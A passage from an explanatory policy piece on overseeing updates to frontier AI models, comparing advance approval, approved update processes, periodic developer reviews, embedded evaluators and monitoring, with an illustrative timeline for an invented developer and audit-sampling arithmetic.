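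An evaluator who is at the company all year could see much of what a single submission leaves out, including incidents during training, abandoned tests, updates that never get a public name, and models used only internally. This could also reduce the reviewer's work, since someone outside the company's management would already know how the latest version differed from the previous one.

The value of these pledges will depend on how much access and independence evaluators get. An evaluator who sees only a few selected dashboards could lend a company credibility without learning much. Evaluators would need to see the current weights, test records and incident reports, and be free to report serious concerns outside the company. Otherwise, the public would learn no more than it does from the federal testing center's unpublished findings. Evaluators may also become reluctant to criticize people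 they have worked beside for years, so a company shouldn't be able to choose its evaluators alone or keep them indefinitely.

### Matching the approaches to the changes

The entries below are judgments drawn from the examples above.

| Approach | Changes it handles well | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Approve changes in advance | Frequent, narrow retraining; planned adjustments to safeguards; new hardware | Unforeseen abilities; broad upgrades; new kinds of attack |
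| Approve the update process | Many routine updates to instructions, tools and software, each with a record | Updates whose effects the developer misjudges |
| Review the developer at intervals | Slow changes across many versions; weak security; internal use; poor decisions | A dangerous model released between reviews |
| Keep watching | New uses, wider access, rare faults, and new evidence about an unchanged model | Harm that can't be undone; most use of open weights |

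### How the pieces could fit together

No regulator yet runs all four for frontier models, and this combination is an inference from the separate examples. The reviewer first does a full review of one version, which becomes the reference version, and approves a plan for routine changes at the same time. Other updates follow graded rules, as they do for medicines. Monitoring runs throughout, and an auditor visits once a year to check that the developer has applied the rules honestly.

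Here is how the invented developer's first year might go:

| Date | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2027 | The first full review ends | The reviewed version becomes the reference version, with a plan for monthly retraining |
| 14 June | A retrained version writes better code, and its hacking score is 1 point above the reference version's | The developer releases it under the plan and records the change |
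| 12 July | The developer gives notice that it will add a web browser | It repeats the short tests with the browser, and may release on 11 August if the reviewer doesn't object |
| 9 August | Another retrained version passes the plan's tests, but an expert finds that it can design laboratory work with viruses | Full review, ending on 23 September; with stronger safeguards, it becomes the new reference version |
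| 4 October | Monitoring shows that some customers are sharing accounts | A condition in the safety case fails, so the developer suspends those accounts |
| 23 March 2028 | Six months have passed since the last full review, and the model has changed | Another full review begins |
| 15 May 2028 | The annual audit begins | The auditor checks a sample of the year's update records |

If the developer made 60 updates that year, one team would need 2,700 days to fully review them all at 45 days each. Here the team spends 90 days on two full reviews after the first, plus time on notices and on supervising the plan.

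The audit is meant to discourage the developer from passing off major changes as minor ones. Suppose the developer misdescribed 3 of the 60 updates, and the auditor picks 20 at random and examines them closely enough to recognize a false description. The auditor would have about a 71% chance of finding at least one of the three. That could deter a company if the penalty were high, but the audit would come too late to prevent harm from an update released months earlier, so the riskiest updates still need approval before release.

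The layers can also share a weakness, because a danger nobody has thought of may be missing from the first review, the plan's tests, the safety case and the auditor's checklist. Adding layers helps most when different people use different methods, for example when an embedded evaluator looks for new abilities without a checklist while software runs the standard tests.

A reviewer would need legal powers to make this work, including powers to see update records, withdraw a plan and send a version back for review. The FDA spent five years on Pre-Cert without the power to require the information it wanted. An AI reviewer without those powers could try out record-keeping and audits with willing developers, but it could not safely excuse them from a full review in return.
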